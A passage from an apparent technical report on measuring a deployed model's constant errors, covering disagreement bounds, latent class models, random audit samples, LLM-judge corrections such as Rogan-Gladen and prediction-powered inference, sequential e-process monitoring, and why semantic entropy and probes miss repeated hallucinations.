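A second model gives the insurer some information that doesn't depend on assumptions about change. If two systems give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. So if they disagree on a share $D$ of cases, their error rates satisfy

$$e_1 + e_2 \geq D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \max(e_1, e_2) \geq \frac{D}{2}$$

If the two models disagree on 90 of the 500 claims, then $D$ is 18% and at least one of them gets at least 9% wrong, more than twice the 4% tolerance. Any disagreement above 8% proves that at least one model exceeds the tolerance, but it doesn't show which one.

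For yes/no decisions, exactly one model is wrong whenever they disagree, so $e_1 + e_2 = D + 2b$, where $b$ is the share of cases on which both are wrong. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can therefore disagree by very different amounts:

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Disagreement | What it proves about the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | At least 10% wrong |
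| Independent | 1% | 18% | At least 9% wrong |
| Half of each model's errors | 5% | 10% | At least 5% wrong |
| Complete | 10% | 0% | Nothing |

When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement sets no upper limit on error, because two models that always agree could both be right every time or wrong every time. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, uses this asymmetry to build alarms. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the software looks for an answer key under which every system would meet it. If there is none, the alarm fires. The alarm can prove that at least one system falls below the minimum, but its silence doesn't prove that they all meet it. This limit matters in practice because different models do share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that three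 leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Another method trains two copies of a model with different randomness and uses the disagreement rate itself as the estimate of error. In the table above, this estimate is correct only in the third row. When Garg and colleagues tested the method, its estimates were off by about 5 percentage points on some image collections but by 24 on unfamiliar handwritten and printed digits.

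Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* that a checking model overestimates the deployed model's accuracy if the two make similar mistakes. They therefore train a group of checkers and push them to disagree with the model on cases that already look wrong. This worked well across 59 tests, but it requires the checkers either to be right about the model's remaining errors or to disagree with each other about them. Checkers trained on last year's shed claims would not meet this requirement, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

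The insurer could also have people label only the 90 disputed claims. Suppose the first model is right on 60 of them and the second on the other 30. The first is then six percentage points more accurate overall, whatever the correct answers to the 410 claims on which they agree. But its error rate could be anywhere from 6%, if both models are right on all 410, to 88%, if both are wrong on all of them.

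Even the ranking can depend on the unlabelled cases if the measure isn't accuracy. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the F1 score, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases found. In its example, two classifiers disagree on three of ten items. With the same labels for those three, the first classifier could score higher than the second (0.2 against 0) or lower (0.8 against 0.86), depending on the correct labels for the other seven.

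### Three or more raters

With enough raters, statisticians can estimate each one's error rate from the pattern of agreement. They treat the correct answer as an unobserved, or *latent*, class and look for the error rates that best explain the ratings. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for mistakes in patient records. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the correct answers from the raters' error rates and estimating the error rates from those answers.

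Whether this can work is partly a matter of counting. Two yes/no raters produce four combinations of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: how often "yes" is correct, plus each rater's rates of false "yes" and false "no". Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, gives the counts for larger groups:

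| Design | Numbers from the data | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Three raters, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one population | 15 | 9 |
| Two raters, two populations | 6 | 6 |

The last row is the design from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980). The design assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the condition is more common in one population than in the other.

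All of these designs also assume that errors are independent given the truth. Among claims that deserve refusal, for example, a mistake by one rater must not make a mistake by another more likely. The arithmetic is simplest if each rater also errs equally often on both kinds of claim. If raters 1 and 2 agree on a share $a_{12}$ of cases, then

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1 - 2e_1)(1 - 2e_2)$$

and combining the three pairs gives

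$$(1 - 2e_1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

If three raters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, each pair agrees on 82% of cases. The right-hand side is then 0.64 and its square root is 0.8, which gives $e_1$ = 10% without using any labels.

The square root could also be −0.8, which makes $e_1$ 90%. Three raters who are usually wrong produce the same data as three who are usually right, with "pay" and "refuse" swapped. Hui and Walter also had two mirror-image solutions and chose between them by assuming that the standard test was better than chance.

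Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, although those patients came from the same sanatorium study. It is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter recommend using tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, and both of these were skin tests.

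### When the raters share errors

Suppose raters 1 and 2 are copies of the same model, wrong on the same 10% of cases, while rater 3 is independent and also wrong 10% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with rater 3 on 82% of cases. The formula gives an error rate of 0% for the copies and 18% for the independent rater. In Torrance's simulations of the full model, estimated error rates were also usually too low for observers who shared errors and too high for independent observers in the same group.

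In the shed example, the estimate leaves out nearly all the errors that the whole group shares. Suppose three models all wrongly pay the 40 shed claims in World B, and each also gets 20 of the other 460 wrong, independently, for a true error rate of 12%. Because they agree on every shed claim, any pair disagrees on only 7.7% of all claims, and the formula estimates each model's error rate at just under 4%.

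*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the full formulas for three tests and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. The data may not reveal that failure. With three raters, the model has as many unknowns as numbers to fit, so none are left to check the fit. Four raters leave six spare numbers, but *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, by van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, reports difficulties even with formal tests of fit.

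Latent class models can still be better than the usual approach of treating one imperfect test as the truth, which is what an operator does when scoring an AI model against a single fallible judge. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence biased the results but was still much better than the usual approach.

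Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several raters. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven language models judge 250 answers ten times each, under three prompts, and compared the results with human labels. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten repeated judgments carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A latent-class model that assumed the judgments were independent underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

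On the balanced half, when Zhang and Martinez allowed for correlation between repeated judgments, their 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers contained the true value about 90% of the time. The intervals that assumed independence had missed it in every setting. But the correction needs at least five judgments per item, and it fails if a judge gives the same verdict each time it judges an item, because the data then show only how often the judge answers "yes".

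Zhang and Martinez also prove that correct labels for a suitably chosen subset of items, such as a random sample, remove the mirror-image problem. The method can then detect a judge that is wrong more often than right, with as few as two judgments per item.

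## Theory: how a checked random sample measures a constant error

Every estimate in the shed example failed because it relied on last year's correct answers, some of which no longer applied. An operator can avoid that problem by finding the correct answers to some of this year's cases. If the operator picks those cases at random, the share that the model got wrong is an unbiased estimate of its error rate on all cases, and the margin of error is simple to calculate. This method requires no assumptions about how the inputs have changed, how confident the model is or whether other models make the same mistakes. An *audit sample* is a set of outputs picked at random from live use and checked against trustworthy labels.

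### Drawing and checking the sample

The insurer starts with a list of every claim the model decided in some period, say the 26,000 from the past year, and uses a random number generator to pick 500. The list must include claims that nobody has questioned, because appeals reveal only some of the errors.

Claims experts then decide each of the 500 from the original documents, without seeing what the model decided. This blind labelling avoids the problem in the earlier example, where a clerk saw the model's suggestions first and accepted most of the bad ones. The experts also need the current policy wording, or they will make the same mistake about sheds as the model.

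Suppose the experts disagree with the model on 60 of the 500 claims. The estimated error rate $\hat e$ is 12%, and the usual 95% interval for a sample of $n$ cases is

$$\hat e \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat e\,(1-\hat e)}{n}}$$

which here is 12% plus or minus 2.85 percentage points, or 9.2% to 14.8%. About 95% of random samples produce an interval that contains the true rate.

Finally, the insurer compares the interval with the 4% tolerance. The whole interval lies above 4%, so the insurer can be confident that the model makes too many errors. The calculation uses no data from earlier periods, so it works just as well if the model has been wrong 12% of the time since its first day. With 25 errors instead of 60, the interval would run from 3.1% to 6.9%, and the insurer would need more labels to tell whether the error rate exceeds 4%.

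Experts make mistakes too, but an insurer that knows how often can correct for the random ones. If they mislabel 5% of claims at random and the model's measured error rate is 15.8%, its true rate is $(15.8 - 5)/(100 - 2 \times 5)$, or 12%. No such correction works for mistakes the experts share with the model, and a larger sample won't help either.

### How many cases to check

Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for a margin of $d$:

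$$n = \frac{1.96^2\; e\,(1-e)}{d^2}$$

Measuring a 12% error rate to within two points takes about 1,014 claims, and halving the margin to one point takes four times as many. The total number of claims hardly matters. A sample of 1,014 gives a margin of 1.96 points if it comes from 26,000 claims and 2.00 points if it comes from 26 million.

Finding out whether the model's error rate exceeds the tolerance takes far fewer labels. Suppose the insurer checks 100 claims and raises an alarm if at least eight are wrong. A model with a 4% error rate sets off the alarm less than 5% of the time, and one with a 12% rate does so about 92% of the time. Smaller excesses are harder to catch. At a 6% error rate, the alarm goes off only about a quarter of the time.

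A sample without any errors doesn't prove that the model makes none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct cases would still be about 5%, so an error-free sample of 300 only rules out rates above roughly 1%. Dividing three by the sample size approximates this limit. To rule out rates above 4%, the insurer must check 74 claims and find no errors.

### Sampling some groups more heavily

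A plain random sample contains few cases from small groups. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a fifth of claims have handwritten invoices and that the model gets 28% of those wrong, against 8% of typed ones. Among 500 random claims, about 100 would be handwritten, and the margin on their error rate would be 8.8 points. In *stratified sampling*, the insurer decides in advance how many cases to draw from each group and then weights the results by the groups' true sizes:

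$$\hat e = 0.8 \times \hat e_{\text{typed}} + 0.2 \times \hat e_{\text{handwritten}}$$

With 250 claims from each group, the margin for handwritten claims falls to 5.6 points, while the margin for the overall rate rises only from 2.85 to 2.9.

*Importance sampling* generalises this by giving each case its own chance of selection. A selected case that had a one in 40 chance counts as 40 cases, and one that had a one in 360 chance counts as 360. Importance sampling needs fewer labels if the operator can guess where the errors are. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs with 12,000 errors, all of them among the 20,000 outputs on which it is least confident. Checking 250 of those 20,000 and 250 of the rest would estimate the overall error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

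Constant errors are often confident ones, though. Suppose the 10,000 least confident outputs contain 6,000 errors and the other 90,000 contain another 6,000. Checking 250 outputs from each group then gives a margin of 2.85 points, the same as a plain random sample of 500. The margin is no smaller because each confident error in the sample stands for 360 outputs, which adds a lot of noise to the estimate.

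Any sampling design must give every case some chance of selection. If the insurer checked only low-confidence claims, it would never check a shed claim, and no weighting could correct for that omission.

### Adding an automated judge

Human labels are expensive, so many operators use an *automated judge*, a model that decides whether another model's output is correct. The judge can check every output, but it also makes mistakes, some of them on the same outputs that the other model got wrong.

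Suppose a larger insurer's model makes 100,000 decisions a year and the judge flags 3% of them as wrong. Experts check a random sample of 500 and find 60 errors. The judge flagged 15 of those 60 and none of the 440 correct decisions. The judge's *sensitivity*, the share of wrong outputs it flags, is therefore 25%, and its *specificity*, the share of correct outputs it doesn't flag, is 100%.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this situation in 1978, for screening tests that miss some cases and raise false alarms on others. If $e$ is the true error rate, $s_1$ the sensitivity and $s_0$ the specificity, the share of outputs that the judge flags is $f = s_1 e + (1 - s_0)(1 - e)$. Solving for $e$ gives

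$$\hat e = \frac{f + s_0 - 1}{s_1 + s_0 - 1} = \frac{0.03 + 1 - 1}{0.25 + 1 - 1} = 0.12$$

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) estimates the error rate by adding the judge's shortfall in the audit sample to the share of all outputs it flagged. In the audit sample, 12% of outputs were wrong and the judge flagged 3%, which is nine percentage points too few. Adding nine points to the 3% it flagged across all outputs also gives 12%.

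The methods agree on the estimate but differ in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance formulas, which lead to these margins:

| Method | Estimated error rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags, uncorrected | 3% | ±0.1 points |
| Human labels alone | 12% | ±2.85 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 12% | ±5.3 points |
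| Prediction-powered inference | 12% | ±2.5 points |

The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest margin of error, but it is the only one that is badly wrong. The margin covers only random sampling error, which is very small with 100,000 outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% on the two kinds of output. The intervals calculated from its raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. The Rogan–Gladen intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

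In the insurer's case, Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge. It uses the audit only to estimate the judge's accuracy, and with 60 errors in the audit, the judge's sensitivity could be between about 14% and 36%. Dividing 3% by those figures gives error rates from about 21% down to 8%. PPI also uses the fact that 60 of the 500 audited outputs were wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the audit sample is drawn at random from the same outputs.

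Even PPI saves few labels here: it needs about 390 human labels to match the precision of 500 without a judge. With a judge that caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged only 1% of correct outputs, it would need about 100. With a judge that flagged nothing, PPI would save no labels, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would become zero divided by zero. So the saving is smallest when the judge misses the same errors as everyone else, which is when the operator most needs the audit.

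A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor $\lambda$. The operator can set $\lambda$ near zero if the judge is so noisy that using it would make the estimate worse. Here the best $\lambda$ is about 0.9, and the margin stays at 2.5 points.

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats the same number of human labels alone. By their formula, with unlimited judged outputs, the judge has to be right about 92% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs if the error rate is 12%, and about 97% of the time if it is 4%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Newer judges may well do better, but the required accuracy rises as errors become rarer.

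False flags also matter more when the thing counted is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% to count how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar criticisms. With those figures, the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves one of 20% almost unchanged.

### Reusing an old correction

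Operators can safely reuse an old audit of the judge only under assumptions much like those in the previous section. Suppose last year's error rate was 4% and the judge flagged a quarter of the errors, or 1% of outputs. This year the error rate is 12% and the judge flags 3% of outputs. Using last year's audit, PPI adds the old three-point shortfall to 3% and gets 6%, while Rogan–Gladen divides 3% by 25% and gets the correct 12%. Lee and colleagues show that whenever the true error rate changes but the judge still flags correct and wrong outputs at the same rates as before, Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased and PPI doesn't.

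But new errors may be of a kind that the judge can't detect. If the extra errors are all shed claims and the judge also wrongly treats sheds as covered by the policy, it still flags only 1% of outputs, and both methods then report 4%.

The same problem can occur when an operator replaces the model. Suppose a new claims model also gets 12% wrong, but the judge catches only 10% of its errors. The judge then flags 1.2% of the new model's outputs. Dividing by the old sensitivity of 25% gives 4.8%, so the error rate seems to have fallen by more than half.

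Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem with real models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Using the same correction for two models can reverse the comparison between them. In the harder of two subjects, Fiedler got a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive.

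Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model before sharing a correction, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save. A judge's quality can also differ between groups of cases, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that allows for this. When a constant error is confined to one group, this version can help only if the audit sample contains enough cases from that group.

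### Looking at the results every week

An insurer that audits 50 claims a week will want to look at the results every week, but ordinary tests don't allow for repeated looks. If each week's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%.

Pooling all the labels so far doesn't solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated 1,000 streams of yes/no outcomes and recalculated an ordinary lower bound as each stream grew. The bound had a 10% chance of being wrong at any one moment, but the share of streams on which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

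A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each new label. The probability that all of them contain the true rate is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. The operator can therefore check after every label and stop at any time, but each interval is somewhat wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

An *e-process* does a similar job for a single yes-or-no question, and it is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each audited claim that the model's error rate is above 4%. If $z_i$ is 1 when claim $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the gambler's money after $t$ claims is

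$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1 + \lambda_i (z_i - 0.04)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the claim. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in PPI++.) With a bet of about 2.08, each wrong claim triples the money and each correct one reduces it by 8.3%. If the true rate is exactly 4%, these balance out and the gambler can expect to end up with $1. The chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. So the insurer raises an alarm at $20. One possible run goes like this:

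| Claims audited so far | Errors so far | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | $1.50 |
| 15 | 2 | $2.90 |
| 26 | 3 | $3.65 |
| 30 | 4 | $8.43 |
| 37 | 5 | $15.01 |
| 42 | 6 | $31.79 |

At a constant error rate of 12%, the alarm goes off after about 60 claims on average, or a little over a week. That is fewer than the fixed sample of 100, although an unlucky run can take much longer.

The bet of 2.08 is best for a true rate of 12%, but the insurer doesn't know the true rate in advance. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, set the bet from the errors seen so far, betting more when the recent average is well above the limit. In this example, the bet under their rule would settle at a smaller value, and the insurer would need roughly 85 claims after an initial period of collecting data.

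This method detects an error more easily if it has been there from the start. If the model first ran at 4% for 500 audited claims, the fixed bet would shrink the gambler's money to a few billionths of a dollar. After a jump to 12%, the gambler would need more than 400 further claims to recover the losses, which would delay the alarm. Timans and colleagues' bound on the detection delay also grows with the time before the change. They shorten the delay by adjusting the bets and using only recent results to set them.

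### Whether the limit comes from the launch

A monitor with a perfect false-alarm guarantee can still miss a constant error if its *null hypothesis*, the state of affairs in which it should stay silent, already includes that error. Podkopaev and Ramdas's main test has the null hypothesis

$$H_0:\; R_{\text{live}} \leq R_{\text{launch}} + \varepsilon$$

where $R$ is the model's average error, or some other measure of loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the operator will accept. They estimate the launch rate from a labelled sample that the model hasn't trained on, and add a margin for uncertainty, which is about 2.5 points for 1,000 cases in their simulation. The alarm fires when the lower bound on the live rate exceeds the sum of all three.

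Suppose the insurer accepts an increase of two points and uses that same margin of 2.5 points:

| Error rate before launch | Live error rate | Limit set from launch | Alarm with that limit | Alarm with a fixed 4% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 8.5% | Silent | Silent |
| 4% | 12% | 8.5% | Fires | Fires |
| 12% | 12% | 16.5% | Silent | Fires |
| 12% | 20% | 16.5% | Fires | Fires |

"Silent" allows for the small chance of a false alarm, and "fires" assumes enough labels. The second row includes a model that did well on its test data but has been wrong 12% of the time since its first day with real customers. The launch limit catches this error because the launch sample didn't contain it. In the third row, the error was already in the launch sample, so the alarm will probably stay silent for as long as the insurer runs it.

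The weakness comes from using a relative limit, and the rest of the method works with any other limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas say that an operator can easily use a fixed limit instead, for example by raising an alarm when accuracy falls below 80% rather than when it falls five points below the training accuracy. Timans and colleagues use a fixed limit throughout, and one of their experiments comes close to testing a constant error. They gave the monitor a stream of images whose mix never changed and had it track many possible cut-offs for flagging an image as unusual, with a 10% limit on the error rate. The monitor ruled out a minority of the cut-offs, which presumably had error rates above 10% from the start.

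Most monitors in this line of work use the launch as their reference. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows that the expected delay of its detector is shorter the further error rises above its training level. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the launch data as coming from conditions in which the model is known to work satisfactorily. If the model does work satisfactorily at launch, a limit based on the launch is reasonable, but somebody first has to compare the launch error rate with a tolerance.

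### What these monitors have caught

The results are good for errors that rise. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones in batches of 50. They set an alarm for a ten-point increase in the error rate. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently set it off, out of the distortions they showed, though this is arguably the mildest one to a human eye. An input drift alert could easily have fired for all of them.

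Zhang and colleagues add PPI to this monitor, so that each human label comes with 15 machine-made ones. They tested it on a small language model answering questions, and made the questions harder from step 200. The model's average error passed the limit at step 280. The monitor with human labels alone raised an alarm at about step 530, and the one with PPI at about step 500. At one human label per step, PPI saved about 30 of the 250 labels otherwise needed after the error passed the limit. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, the alarm came at about step 450. The guarantee limited the chance of ever having a false alarm to 25%, and a monitor with a stricter limit would take longer to raise an alarm.

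Other versions use no labels after launch. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict which cases the deployed model will get badly wrong, and count how often it predicts a large error. Their second models were poor at predicting the size of an error, but still found 40% to 90% of the large ones. Usually less than a quarter of the cases they flagged were false alarms, although the share reached 40% in some tests.

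The false-alarm guarantee then also requires the assumption that the second model does not wrongly pick out more good cases in live use than it did at launch. Even if this assumption holds, the monitor can still miss an error like the one on sheds, because nothing in the old labels would lead the second model to predict it.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, apply a similar idea to models that keep adjusting themselves to new data, using the model's own uncertainty in place of a second model. Their method needs the uncertainty only to rank cases, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. But the model will rank its confident errors among the safest cases.

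### Waiting for labels

Some correct answers arrive late, and the operator can't pay to get them sooner. A bank may learn within weeks that a card payment was fraudulent, but it can take months or years to find out whether a medical prediction was right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the blind period. To test what an operator could detect during it, Solozobov took about 590,000 card transactions, introduced various kinds of drift and withheld the labels for 30 to 180 days. Indirect signals, such as shifts in the model's inputs and scores, always revealed changes in the inputs, but never revealed a change in which transactions were fraudulent when the inputs stayed the same.

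Late labels are less of a problem for a constant error than for a changing one, because an error rate measured on three-month-old decisions still applies today. The main drawback is the wait for the first result. If the insurer's labels take 90 days to arrive, the claims model makes about 500 more wrong decisions in that time than the tolerance allows.

A more serious mistake is to use the labels as they come in. Suppose a sample of 500 contains 60 errors, and after a month the insurer has heard about 20 of them and nothing about the other claims. If it counts silence as correct, the error rate is 4%, exactly the tolerance. The insurer should instead fix the sample on the day of the decisions and calculate the rate once every label in it is due, or pay experts to decide the sampled claims early. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor can take labels in delayed batches, so waiting postpones its alarms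 without weakening the guarantee. (Waiting doesn't help where the system's own decision prevents the label from ever existing.)

### Cases that nobody else reviews

Random audits matter most where the model's decision is final. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that would report an X-ray as normal without a radiologist seeing it. UK rules currently prohibit this, because a human has to sign off each report. Such systems could let radiologists, who are in short supply, spend their time on abnormal X-rays.

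Hospitals find reporting errors partly through discrepancy audits, but Nash and colleagues point out that these are no longer available when no radiologist reports the film. Reports of harm are a poor replacement because hospitals report few of the problems they have with medical devices. A system could therefore miss the same kind of small tumour every day for a long time while the share of films reported as normal stays steady.

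Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the films that the AI has called normal. The sample sizes are manageable. Suppose a system reports 100,000 films a year as normal, and its hospitals will accept a missed abnormality on at most 0.5% of them, or 500 films. If radiologists read about 600 random films and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit. Reading those films would take 0.6% of the work the system had saved.

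The radiologists shouldn't know which films are being audited, since they may only glance at a film if they know it came from a pile marked "normal". Nash and colleagues also propose putting some normal films back on radiologists' lists to maintain their sense of what normal looks like. Mixing the audit films into those lists would serve both purposes.

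## Experiments on detectors that use a model's disagreement with itself or its confidence

A random audit estimates how many of a model's outputs are wrong, but it identifies only the errors in its sample. Researchers have therefore built detectors that score every answer as the model produces it, so that people can review the doubtful ones. Most of these detectors measure either how much a model's answers differ when it gets the same question several times or how much probability the model assigns to its own words. Both measures often work well on errors that vary from run to run, but much less well on errors that the model repeats.

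### Semantic entropy

To compute semantic entropy, a program puts the same question to a language model several times, with some randomness, and groups the answers by meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the score is

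$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the question is which of the widely used structural metals is the lightest. The correct answer is magnesium, but Tan and colleagues list "aluminium" as an example of a repeated error on this question. Ten samples might go like this:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "aluminium" 5 times, "magnesium" 3, "titanium" 2 | 1.03 | 70% |
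| "aluminium" 10 times | 0 | 100% |
| "magnesium" 10 times | 0 | 0% |

The top score comes from $-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2)$. Ten different answers would score 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. A detector that flags scores above 0.5 would catch the split answers and pass both unanimous sets. No cut-off could separate the unanimous sets, because they have the same score.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning they depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib on one run and a similar but wrong one on the next. They distinguish this from being consistently wrong, for example because the training data contained a common misconception, and say that it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad.

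Farquhar and colleagues measured performance with the *AUROC*, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and the best of three rival methods averaged 0.70. Because the wrong answers included consistent ones, they reasonably concluded from this result that arbitrary errors were a large part of the total. But the models were LLaMA 2, Falcon and an early Mistral, all from 2023, and the mix of errors can change as models improve.

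### Repeated errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues used their strict test, in which all 16 answers must have the same wrong meaning, to count repeated and inconsistent errors in models of different sizes. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, they found:

| Model | Repeated errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 |
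| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 |

"B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. From the smallest Llama to the largest, inconsistent errors fell by about two thirds while repeated errors more than tripled. But in both families, repeated errors peaked in a mid-sized model and then levelled off or fell a little. On SciQ, a set of science questions, they stayed roughly level or rose slightly with size.

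A plausible explanation is that larger models correct some repeated errors but also give the same wrong answer every time to some questions where smaller models' answers varied. The totals can't confirm this because they don't track individual questions across models. They also depend on how the test samples answers. The number of repeated errors dropped steeply over the first few samples and levelled off after about ten, and more random sampling would probably have lowered it further.

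### Four detectors on the same errors

Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on four models:

- **Token probability** is the average log-probability that the model gave to the words (strictly, *tokens*, which are words or parts of words) in its answer.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model assigns to "True" when someone shows it its own answer and asks whether it is true or false.
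- **Semantic entropy** here uses ten samples.
- **A probe** is a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations. It learns from answers that somebody has already labelled right or wrong.

For each model and dataset, they compared the same number of repeated and inconsistent errors with the same number of right answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors, Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ | Repeated errors, Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ | Repeated errors, range over all models and datasets |
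|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, tested on the dataset it trained on | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, tested on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three detectors that need no training when errors were inconsistent, and the worst when errors were repeated. Its AUROC of 0.46 on repeated errors is slightly worse than guessing because right answers sometimes vary. For example, if every repeated error scored zero and 8% of right answers scored above zero, the detector would rank those right answers as more suspicious than every error. The remaining right answers would tie with the errors, and ties count as half, so the AUROC would be 0.46.

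The probe did best on repeated errors, but the test conditions were favourable because all the wrong answers in its training examples were repeated errors. An operator's labelled examples would include both kinds and, in these models, mostly inconsistent errors. The probe also did worse on repeated errors when it was trained on trivia and tested on science, or the reverse.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations (2026)* goes further and argues that methods reading a model's static internal activations "fail fundamentally" on what it calls stubborn hallucinations. It proposes a detector that uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a calculation is to small changes. An AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 is well short of reliable, but it isn't a fundamental failure, because the activations evidently carry some information about repeated errors that the answers don't.

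### How much of the gap comes from the definition

Testing semantic entropy on repeated errors is somewhat circular. Tan and colleagues select these errors because the samples agree, and semantic entropy measures whether samples agree, so it had little chance of doing well. The result measures the size of a known weakness. Token probability has a milder version of the problem, since a model that always gives the same answer must assign that answer a high probability. The probe's decline, from 0.92 to 0.79 in the Llama example, is better evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect in general.

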